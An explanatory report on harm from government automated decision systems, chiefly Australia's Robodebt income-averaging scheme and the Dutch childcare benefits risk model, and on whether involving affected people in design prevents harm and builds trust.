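# Harm from automated decisions, the exclusion of affected people from design, and trust

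## What is an automated decision, who does it affect, and what does it mean to trust it?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or strongly shapes a decision that an official makes. Governments use these systems to assess welfare claims, allocate care and select files for investigation. Companies use them to screen job applicants, score borrowers and choose tenants. Some have gone badly wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments from welfare recipients who did not owe them, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. The people harmed by these errors had no part in designing the systems. Many researchers and campaigners conclude that affected people should help design such software because this would prevent harm and lead people to trust the result. Both claims depend on terms that writers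 use loosely.

### Rules, scores and officials

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. A programmer might set a rule that a claimant with savings above a certain limit gets nothing, and the software applies it to everyone. If the rule is wrong, it is wrong for everyone it covers, but a person who reads it can find the mistake. Machine learning software works from records of past claimants, including which of them committed fraud, without a programmer writing the rule. It finds the characteristics that went together with fraud and scores each new claimant by how closely they resemble the earlier fraudsters. The score is a guess about an individual based on the behaviour of a group, so it will be wrong about some people even when the software works as designed.

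Systems also differ in how much of a decision they leave to an official. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out when federal departments must follow the country's rules on automated decisions. It covers full automation, where the system decides alone, and partial automation, where the system contributes to an officer's decision. A score, a recommendation or a summary of the file on the officer's screen is enough to count as a contribution. A system is covered if it assists or replaces human judgment, whether it uses fixed rules or a neural network. Software is not covered if it only carries out a calculation or applies a criterion that the law already spells out, such as a minimum age of 18. That exclusion is safe only where the calculation follows the law, which Robodebt's calculation did not do.

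Even a cautious system within these limits can do harm. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola in a Dutch city. The system contains no machine learning. It turns the written law on welfare eligibility into software rules, legal experts check the result, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The city still labels it high risk. When the researchers asked eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations to map the system, their contributions revealed potential hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not, including denial of benefits and citizens' inability to contest a wrong decision.

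European law instead draws the line at decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. A company might hope to avoid this rule by selling a score and leaving the decision to its customer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and pointed out that its customers made the decisions.

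The Court held that the score was itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. SCHUFA's reading would also have left the applicant without an explanation, because the agency would not owe her one if it had decided nothing, and the lender did not know how the agency had reached the score. The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22, but a draft compromise among member governments in the Council appears to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights campaign group EDRi.

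A decision therefore falls outside Article 22 if an official genuinely weighs the score, but Canada's rules still cover it. The wider definition is more useful for studying harm, since an official can have the final say but rarely use it.

### The people a system decides about

Writers on AI often use "stakeholders" for people in very different positions. *Which Humans?* (2025) gives the example of child welfare, where agencies rely on software to assess risk and to help determine where a child lives. Caseworkers use the software, and foster children and foster families live with the result. Both groups know things that the designers do not, but a caseworker may lose discretion, while a child may lose a home. The general public pays for the software and elects the politicians who approve it, but the software will never make a decision about most of them. "Affected people" here means those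 about whom the system decides.

Even work that sets out to be inclusive can easily overlook the people affected by a decision. De Troya and colleagues counted municipal staff as "direct stakeholders" and ombudsmen and civil society organisations as "indirect" ones, so people who apply for welfare belonged to neither group. The researchers reasoned that people can recognise harm without technical knowledge but often need expertise to prove it, which ombudsmen and campaigners can supply. This is a good argument for including representatives, but they are not interchangeable with the people they represent. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording who has influenced an AI system, would require intermediaries to declare their role for this reason.

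### Where a say could come in

Suppose a welfare agency wants software to find fraud. Someone has to decide whether to build it at all, since more inspectors or a clearer claim form might work instead. Someone also has to decide its goal, which might be only to recover the most money or also to find people who claim less than the law allows them. Later decisions include what data the software may use (such as claimants' addresses), how many mistakes the agency will tolerate, and what claimants can do if the system is wrong about them. Affected people could have a say in any of these decisions, but the early ones limit the later ones. If the agency consults claimants only about the appeal form, they can do little to stop a system that should not exist.

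The tolerable number of mistakes matters to more people than technicians, as an example shows. In a group of 10,000 claimants, 200 are fraudsters. The system catches 60% of them, or 120 people, but it also flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claimants, or 490 people. About 80% of the 610 people it flags are therefore innocent, and statisticians call them false positives.

The 5% and the 80% both describe the same system correctly. The first is the chance that the system flags an honest claimant. The second is the chance that a flagged claimant is honest, and it is the one that matters to an official with a flagged file on the desk. They lie so far apart because honest claimants vastly outnumber fraudsters, and a small share of a large group is still a lot of people. If *p* is the share of fraudsters among claimants, *s* the share of fraudsters that the system catches and *f* the share of honest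 claimants that it flags, the chance that a flagged person is a fraudster is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.049) ≈ 0.20.

If 2,000 of the 10,000 claimants were fraudsters, only a quarter of the people the same software flagged would be innocent. With 200 fraudsters, half of the flagged people would be guilty only if the agency cut *f* from 5% to about 1.2% and still caught as many fraudsters. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. The system is correct for 94.3% of claimants, but software that flagged nobody would be correct for 98%.

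An agency that uses scores can usually flag fewer innocent people by raising the score at which it flags someone, but it will then miss more fraudsters. Whether it is acceptable to flag 490 honest people in order to catch 120 dishonest ones depends on what happens to the people flagged. It may be acceptable if an official phones them, but it is much harder to defend if their payments stop until they prove their innocence. Claimants know better than programmers how much harm a month without payments does.

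### From being told to holding a veto

How much say people have is separate from what they have a say in. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sets out eight rungs, which rank the ways American officials involved poor residents in urban programmes. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents' support or correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents may listen, speak and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein calls these three rungs tokenism. Residents hold real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

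Arnstein describes how officials in Providence, Rhode Island, proposed six playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half black and half white, four of them in the white district. When black representatives pointed this out, an official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most residents clearly did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Consultation did sometimes work. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education, but agreed to set up credit institutions instead after residents explained that the storekeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. But Arnstein objected that nothing obliged officials to listen. She also admitted that her ladder of participation is a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc.

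Four degrees of participation are enough to describe how much say people have over an automated system that affects them. An agency informs claimants when it publishes a description of its fraud software, and asks them when it runs a survey or a workshop. It decides jointly with them if, for example, their representatives vote on the score at which the software flags a claim. With a veto, they can stop the system. *Co-Producing AI* (2025), a proposal that grew out of four workshops, would give communities a veto at every stage, from framing the problem to maintenance. People can use a veto to block a bad system, but a veto alone does not let them design a better one.

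Actual projects rarely get this far. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI systems whose designers reported participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model's features, objective or decision thresholds, which is where a figure like the 490 comes from. None let them rule out AI, because each had started as an AI project. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80, and most projects met them only once. Ordinary projects, which don't claim to be participatory, probably involve people less. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, where expert institutions define the problem, choose the metrics and control the updates while the public offers feedback.

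The practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed blamed limited participation on time, money and their managers. One argued that a two-hour session was better than nothing, and that people are too busy to sit in on every decision. That is true, and it is a reason not to involve everyone in everything, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving people out of the few decisions that matter most.

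### Trust and the words near it

Trust is a willingness to be subject to a system or an institution in the expectation that it will act properly. The system or institution is trustworthy if that expectation is sound. Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision or a system to be, and legitimacy is their acceptance that an institution has the right to decide, even against them. A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. A claimant may think the fraud software unfair and still trust the agency, because she expects an official to correct mistakes. She may distrust the agency but accept that parliament gave it the power to decide. Or she may trust the software completely without having heard of the 490.

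Trust, acceptance and trustworthiness are different things, so a survey question about one does not measure another. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appears more than a hundred times in the average paper, yet only about a tenth of the papers focus on it. Biały and colleagues define acceptance as willingness to use a technology, which means little for a welfare claimant who has to use the system to get her rent money. A patient who reports trust in a diagnostic system may really be expressing trust in the hospital. Opinion surveys do not measure trustworthiness, which requires an audit of what the system does.

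Perceived fairness can also differ from statistical fairness, for which computer scientists have formal tests. Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group, and equalised odds requires it to have the same rates of correct and mistaken flags in each. Suppose the 10,000 claimants belong to two ethnic groups of 5,000, with 100 fraudsters in each. If the system catches 60 fraudsters and flags 245 honest people in each group, it passes both tests, but all 490 honest people it flagged may still think it unjust.

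Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that people will not trust or accept a system they see as unjust. This is a prediction, since their framework is at an early stage and has no data yet. They also expect trust in an institution to make its systems look fairer. If they are right, a survey that finds perceived fairness and trust rising together cannot show which came first.

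### Why being heard might matter

The idea that having a say makes people trust a decision predates today's decision-making software. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran experiments with mock legal disputes. People rated a procedure as fairer when the parties controlled the presentation of their own case, and this held for losers as well as winners. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader set of criteria, under which a fair procedure should treat people consistently, suppress bias, use accurate information, allow the correction of mistakes, represent the concerns of those it affects and respect ethical standards. Software does very well on consistency but may do badly on correction and representation.

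Researchers call the gain from being heard the voice effect. In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed this research and reported that fair outcomes matter more for people's satisfaction with a decision, while fair procedures matter more for their view of the institution that made it. If so, a claimant who loses her benefit after a proper hearing would be unhappy with the result but would lose less trust in the agency. The review covers perceived fairness, and a procedure can seem fair without being fair.

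Why voice works is less settled. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) distinguishes instrumental from non-instrumental explanations. On the instrumental account, people want to speak because it may get them a better result. Cropanzano et al. (2001) describe a relational model and a moral model alongside it. In the relational model, which owes much to the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, people take a hearing as a sign that the authority regards them as full members of the group. In the moral model, people care about fair treatment for its own sake, so they may object when a stranger is treated unfairly.

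If people value voice only as a way to influence the result, a hearing that cannot change the result should not make a procedure seem fairer. In 1990 Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work goal only after the experimenter had already fixed it. These students still rated the procedure as fairer than did students who could not comment at all, though less fair than did students who spoke beforehand. People seem to have both instrumental and non-instrumental reasons for valuing voice, so an agency might raise perceived fairness through consultation, Arnstein's fourth rung, without changing its software.

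Applying the theory to design takes a further step, because Thibaut and Walker's disputants spoke about their own cases, while people involved in design have a voice in rules that will later apply to thousands of others. A claimant whom the system flags next year was probably not at the workshop. She may feel that people like her had a say, or she may never learn that they did. People also tend to rate a procedure as fairer when it decides in their favour (outcome favourability), so an experiment on voice has to vary the outcome separately from whether people get a hearing.

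Political scientists group similar ideas under the term legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between. For the fraud software, input concerns whether claimants could influence its aims, throughput concerns whether the agency runs it openly and corrects its errors, and output concerns whether it finds fraud without doing too much harm to honest people. Researchers can measure the three separately by asking respondents whether people like them could influence the decision, whether the process was fair and appropriate, and whether the decision will achieve its goals.

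## How did Australia's Robodebt demand money that people did not owe?

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a programme popularly known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared the earnings that claimants had reported with those in the tax office's records. When the figures disagreed, claimants had to explain why, and the department billed those who could not. The software applied one incorrect rule, which was simple enough to check by hand.

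### From a tax record to a debt

Australian law bases benefits on fortnightly income. Claimants report what they earned in the past two weeks, and above a certain point their benefit falls as their earnings rise. The tax data covered a whole year, so the department could not compare it directly with the fortnightly reports. Instead, it used income averaging, which divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each of them.

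The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that officials had seldom used averaging before the scheme. When they did, they usually had the claimant's agreement and some other evidence that her income had been regular. Robodebt removed both safeguards. The Attorney-General's Department summarised the commission's findings chapter by chapter, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released the summary.

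The department wrote to the claimant about the discrepancy, and from July 2016 it expected her to answer online. If she did not reply or did not finish, the software used the average and calculated a debt. No official had to look at the case until early 2017, when the minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step. Whoever demands money normally has to show that it is owed, but here the claimant had to show that she did not owe it. The department looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the inquiry. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might have to look for payslips from a café job she had left five years earlier. By January 2017 parliament had removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts and allowed the department to stop some debtors from leaving the country. Debt collectors pursued people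 who did not pay.

A simplified example, with invented figures, shows how averaging creates a debt. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Then she loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit, earning nothing, which she correctly reports. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100 a fortnight, so she is entitled to all of it. The tax office has A$26,000 on record for her. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no pay, and the system concludes that in each of those she received

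(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450

too much. Over 13 fortnights that makes A$5,850. Her true debt is zero.

Averaging has moved half of her wages from the months when she was working to the months when she was on benefit. The tax office would have the same annual income, A$26,000, on record for a man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed the benefit for half the year and did not tell Centrelink about his job. He really would owe A$5,850, but averaging uses only the annual total, so it calculates the same debt for her.

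The method therefore works for people with steady pay, which few people on benefits have. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, analysed the government's data on this, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes. He pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are an obvious problem, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student can finish her course in November and start a full-time job in December of the same tax year. Whiteford had noticed in 2017 that the department seemed to be averaging incomes, and thought "they can't possibly have done that".

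### What it took from people

The department recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* gives a slightly lower sum of A$721 million from around 400,000 people. The department twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who later launched a class action, for more than A$14,000 (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), and others went without food.

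Some people died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two such deaths in which the family had named the scheme as a factor. In one case the department had known since September 2015 that the man suffered from anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. His file should have carried a marker that he was vulnerable but did not, and the internal investigation into his death failed to notice the omission. The Commission found that no death led either of the departments involved to review the scheme as a whole.

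The legal fault was that an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and the law lets officials use one instead only in a few specified circumstances. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone. A ruling that year found the scheme unlawful, and in 2020 the government settled the class action. The New Daily valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion in 2023, but The New Daily (2024) put it at A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. Most of the settlement was money that people should never have lost, and only A$112 million was compensation.

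The Royal Commission then uncovered facts that the first settlement had not considered, and the claimants' lawyers reopened the matter. On 23 June 2026, Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 registered claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, around three times what the scheme had collected. The government expects to pay claimants before the end of 2026. The company that financed the class action is still disputing its own share. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported its appeal in August.

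### What officials knew before the launch

The idea of averaging income came from the Department of Human Services' compliance branch, which was under pressure to find more overpayments. In a minute of June 2014, its officers argued that the Social Security Act already allowed averaging, but they had misread a provision that allows it only in particular cases. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law and the policy, advised that a debt worked out by spreading income over a year "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The compliance branch also had a 2014 analysis that compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% of them differed, so averaging was too unreliable to use for billing people. Some of those people did owe money, but a different amount.

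In January 2015 a Social Services official again advised strongly against the plan. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then redrafted the brief for the social services minister, Scott Morrison, leaving out the words "smoothing" and "averaging" and any mention of the need for new legislation. Social Services staff put the legal point back, but in softer language, and Morrison signed the brief on 20 February. The version that went to the Cabinet committee on spending on 25 March again left out averaging and included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed".

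Holmes found that Withnell set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet. She also found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. He had been informed in the brief that averaging needed new legislation, but did not ask why the later proposal contradicted this. Morrison rejects the finding. In March 2026 he repeated that he had relied on his departments' advice and that the advice was wrong, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'*.

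Only officials and ministers took part in these discussions, and even among them Human Services was reluctant to tell Social Services much. The Attorney-General's Department summary of this period mentions no consultation with claimants or the organisations that represent them. Claimants did take part in a pilot in May and June 2015, but only as test subjects. The department tried out the process on 2,600 of them, and about 60% never responded to its attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed.

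That figure should have stopped the launch. In April an official had given policy advice supporting the plan, on condition that claimants could declare their earnings for each fortnight and that averaging was the last resort. If six in ten people do not reply, averaging is used for most people. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Campbell, but an email in November 2015, when the programme had been running since July, recorded Withnell's decision not to send it to her.

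### What happened to the warnings

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw in 2015 that the new process could not gather the information needed to work out a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then more senior managers. In January 2017 Campbell told all staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor received the email and wrote to Campbell directly, according to The Canberra Times. Holmes found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns or those of another whistleblower.

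By this time the scheme was under heavy public attack. The department had disclosed that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. But 20% was too low, because the other 80% included people whose debt was based on an average that they had failed to disprove, as the woman in the example would have been.

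The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), the main umbrella body for welfare organisations, took its objections to Tudge. He dealt with the practical ones and made the online system easier to use. He did nothing about the two most important objections, which were to averaging itself and to shifting the burden of proof onto claimants. In December 2016 he had gone on television to tell people with debts that "you may end up in prison". In early 2017 the government responded to its critics through the media and singled out some claimants who had complained. Holmes called Tudge's use of claimants' information in this way an abuse of power.

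Outside checks also failed to stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. Those claimants won their cases, but the department kept averaging other people's income. In January 2017 an acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained. Campbell had staff stop work on the advice. Holmes concluded that she feared it would expose the scheme to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was then investigating it. Both departments later deceived the Ombudsman's office. The government's digital agency had four days to review the online system instead of the four weeks it expected, and asked that nobody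 present its work as an endorsement, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

Holmes identified the beginning of 2017 as the point when the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. The department had carried out 220,439 reviews under the first online version by then and carried out another 928,751 afterwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). About four in five reviews therefore took place after the problems had become apparent.

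Few officials have faced consequences. SBS News reported in 2024 that a public service inquiry had found breaches of the code of conduct by Campbell, her successor Renée Leon and ten unnamed officials. Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate but decided in 2025 to do so. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, from March 2026, reports its findings that Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to investigators could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

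### What consultation could have caught

ACOSS's *Submission to the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) argued that the government should develop such systems openly with the people who use them and with social security lawyers, advocates and academics. It called this "the best way to detect problems in a program before they do harm".

Consulting claimants could have exposed some of Robodebt's problems. They could have told the department that they would not have payslips from 2011, and that many of them would never see or understand its letters. When Services Australia finally consulted them in 2025, an advocate said that some people only learn that their payments have stopped when they try to spend the money. Participants also described cold letters written in bureaucratic language. Knowing this might have helped the department understand why 60% of people did not respond to the pilot. Advocates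 could also have told it which people needed a phone call or a visit before it sent them a bill.

With averaging, however, the department already knew what claimants and their lawyers would have said. Claimants' hours went up and down from week to week, and staff had found that 95% of the averaged debts were wrong as a result. Government lawyers had said in 2014 that the method was probably illegal.

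Consultation might still have helped by making the plan public. It was easy to remove the word "averaging" from a paper for busy ministers, but welfare lawyers would probably have asked how the department would calculate the debts. If they had asked before March 2015, the legal problem might have come out before the government promised the savings in its budget. But officials who were willing to mislead Cabinet could have given the lawyers the same assurance that nothing would change.

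In 2017 ACOSS told the responsible minister, Tudge, exactly what was wrong, and he improved the website but kept averaging. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether consultation would have helped, and the result is discouraging. The test is not quite fair, because by then Tudge believed that Cabinet's decision bound him, and abandoning averaging would have meant admitting that the scheme had been wrong from the start. Advice is easier to act on before a launch. But being consulted gave ACOSS no power to stop the scheme, and in the end it took a court ruling to do that. A right to block the scheme, or a rule that ministers must see the legal advice, would probably have protected claimants better than consultation.

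### What the Commission recommended and what followed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes recommendations of both kinds. Holmes wanted any legal advice on whether a plan needs new legislation to go to Cabinet with the plan, so that legal doubts would not disappear again. The government preferred to give ministers summaries of the advice. In 2026 the NACC judged that the changes the government had by then made to the budget process and to departments' dealings with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent this type of corruption.

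Four recommendations concern consultation. When Services Australia designs a compliance programme, it should work out which vulnerable people the programme may affect and consult advocacy bodies about them (11.4). The government should consider a reference group through which people on income support could describe their experiences (12.2). It should consult the main advocacy bodies before it implements projects that modify the social security system (12.3), and Services Australia should hold "genuine and receptive consultation" with front-line staff on new programmes (13.1). None of the four would give anyone a vote or a veto. Recommendation 12.3 also allows consultation to come too late. Cabinet's spending committee considered Robodebt in March 2015 and the department launched it in July, so consulting advocacy bodies in May would have satisfied the recommendation after the important decision.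 In its reply to recommendation 10.1, the government goes further and promises to learn what recipients need before it makes policy and investment decisions.

Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language that they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms (17.1). She also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use (17.2). Publishing the rules might have done more against Robodebt than any of the consultation measures. Whiteford could not believe in 2017 that the department was averaging, and a published rule would have shown him that it was.

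In November 2023 the government accepted every recommendation, some only in principle, except a closing proposal to repeal the law that keeps Cabinet documents secret. It committed to a legal framework for automated decisions. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of such decisions in March 2026, while the government was bringing new assessment tools into disability and aged care.

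The reference group has so far only been trialled. Its organisers first surveyed over 200 members of the public and interviewed 11 claimants and 13 advocacy groups. They then held five online sessions between January and May 2025, described in an internal paper that Services Australia (2026) released in July 2026. Participants discussed how to make services more humane, support people with complex needs and improve the website. The agenda did not include debt calculation or any other automated decision. One participant said, "I felt heard, I felt hope". But by the fourth session, members were making it clear that the group would fail unless the agency told them what it had done with their advice. In the paper, Services Australia acknowledges the risk that it will not act on what it hears, and that past experience has made advocates wary. The organisers proposed continuing for another 12 months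 and were still waiting for a decision when they wrote the paper.

They had also found no good way to pay members. Benefit rules count any regular payment from the agency as income, so a claimant who joined the group could end up owing Centrelink money for taking part. Parliament can solve this problem when it wants to, as it did in September 2026 by exempting the Robodebt compensation from the income test. OPAX's record of the bill's progress, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), shows that both houses passed it within a week.

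## What did an algorithm contribute to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

The algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal played a smaller part than the one in Robodebt, though people often mention the two together as cases of algorithms ruining families. Robodebt's software calculated the false debts itself, whereas the Dutch model only picked applications for officials to check. The ruinous sums came from a rule that the tax office had adopted and the highest administrative court had upheld. Officials made the debts much harder to escape by treating parents as fraudsters. Much of the harm would probably have happened without the model, though it influenced which families were harmed.

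### Advances first, checks later

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of working parents' registered childcare costs. The benefits division of the tax office runs the scheme, which covered about 583,000 households in 2020. A parent estimates her income and childcare hours, receives monthly advances, and learns the final amount afterwards. She must pay a share of the cost herself and be able to prove that she did. The benefit is highest for the lowest incomes, so the poorest parents have the most to repay if the office takes it back.

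Until 2011 the division's computers could not check applications before it paid, and checks came up to five years later. Van Nispen (2024), the member of parliament who chaired the second of two inquiries into the scandal, described this as a mass process that put large financial risks on ordinary people. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and includes the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The government refused, arguing that the division had to work like a machine and that exceptions would be sand in the gears, according to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a report by a committee of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The judges' governing council had also warned that such a clause could produce a stream of appeals, according to the *Opinion on the Legal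 Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law.

### How the model picked applications

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a criminal gang had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The government promised more checks before payment, and the benefits division began using a risk model that April. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from junior finance minister Alexandra van Huffelen, explains how the model worked.

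Staff trained a machine learning system on thousands of earlier applications, some correct and some not. Every month the system gave a risk score between 0 and 1 to each draft decision on a new application or a change to an existing one. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. Meanwhile, the office held back a new applicant's first payment, sometimes for months, or the increase that an existing claimant had asked for.

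The official who opened the file knew neither the score nor the reason for it. This meant the official could not treat a high score as proof against the parent, but also could not ask her about whatever had raised it. If the official found a mistake, the office asked for documents. If she did not send them, or the office failed to record them properly, it could wrongly cut her benefit. Checked applications then went back into the model as new examples, so it may have learned what an incorrect application looked like partly from the office's own errors.

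The model used several dozen indicators, one of which was whether the applicant was Dutch. Others included income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, the number of children, the type of childcare and its distance from home. A small personal contribution often raised the score a lot, because officials had found more mistakes in such applications.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated that indicator in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. The authority found records of the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, so the common claim that it penalised people for dual nationality is wrong. But it raised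 the score of a Polish mother who lived legally in the Netherlands and was entitled to the benefit. An indicator that combined citizenship with lawful residence would have been a better guide to who was entitled. The authority therefore ruled that the use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory, though it did not find enough evidence to call it racial discrimination. Van Huffelen wrote that the division had dropped the indicator in 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes.

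Fraud investigators at the tax office also used nationality without the model. In 2014, after a tip about suspicious tax returns from 120 to 150 people, they pulled the records of all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare benefit, and found no clear link between nationality and abuse. These searches did record second nationalities, which may help explain the tax office's admission, reported in DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, that it gave 11,000 people extra scrutiny for having dual nationality. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million, according to the tax news site Nextens.

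Even without nationality as an input, the model would have selected some groups disproportionately. Applicants without Dutch citizenship, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. Van Huffelen attributed this partly to poor families receiving the largest benefits, but she could not rule out bias. Staff had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and how much money it brought in, but they did not properly examine whom it was selecting until late 2019, when the division stopped using it.

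The model itself delayed parents' money and exposed them to a check. That could be serious for a family with no savings, as the ministry acknowledged. If the check found a mistake, the consequences for the parents depended on a different decision.

### Why a small mistake cost the whole benefit

In an invented example, a mother has childcare bills of €12,000 a year. The state pays 90%, or €10,800, and she should pay the other €1,200 but can prove she paid only €1,000. A proportionate rule would entitle her to 90% of the proven €11,800, or €10,620, so she would owe €180. Under the tax office's "all-or-nothing" approach, she would lose her right to the benefit for the whole year and owe €10,800, even though the money had already gone to the childminder. A missing signature could have the same result, and the office could reclaim benefits from up to five years back.

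The law did not clearly require the office to cut the benefit to nothing when a parent had not paid her share. Article 26 of the benefits act made parents liable for "the entire amount of the recovery", but it did not set how much the office should recover. In 2009 the office asked the state's lawyer whether it could cut the benefit to nothing in such cases. He advised it to judge every case individually and saw room for a proportionate award, but called the strict reading arguable. The office chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters, and took the question to court.

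Some parents won in the lower courts. The tax office appealed, and the Council of State sided with it. Officials then treated the rulings as proof that they had no choice. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior minister responsible, wanted one group of parents to pay only the contribution they had missed. After a Council of State ruling that December, his officials told him the law no longer allowed this, and he gave way. Two years later tax officials proposed collecting only the missing contribution. Officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, did not want to change the rule. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, had offered to raise the proposal with the social affairs minister but forgot, and his officials did not remind him.

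Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued that neither the tax office nor the courts had to act as they did. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), he called it "out of all proportion to make someone repay €10,000" over a claim for €10. The court's later conduct supports him. On 23 October 2019, before parliament had changed Article 26, the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach and began to apply the principle of proportionality. Van Nispen's inquiry put part of the blame on politicians for leaving the article unclear and omitting the hardship clause. Both criticisms can be right, since a clearer law would have left the tax office and the court less room to be harsh.

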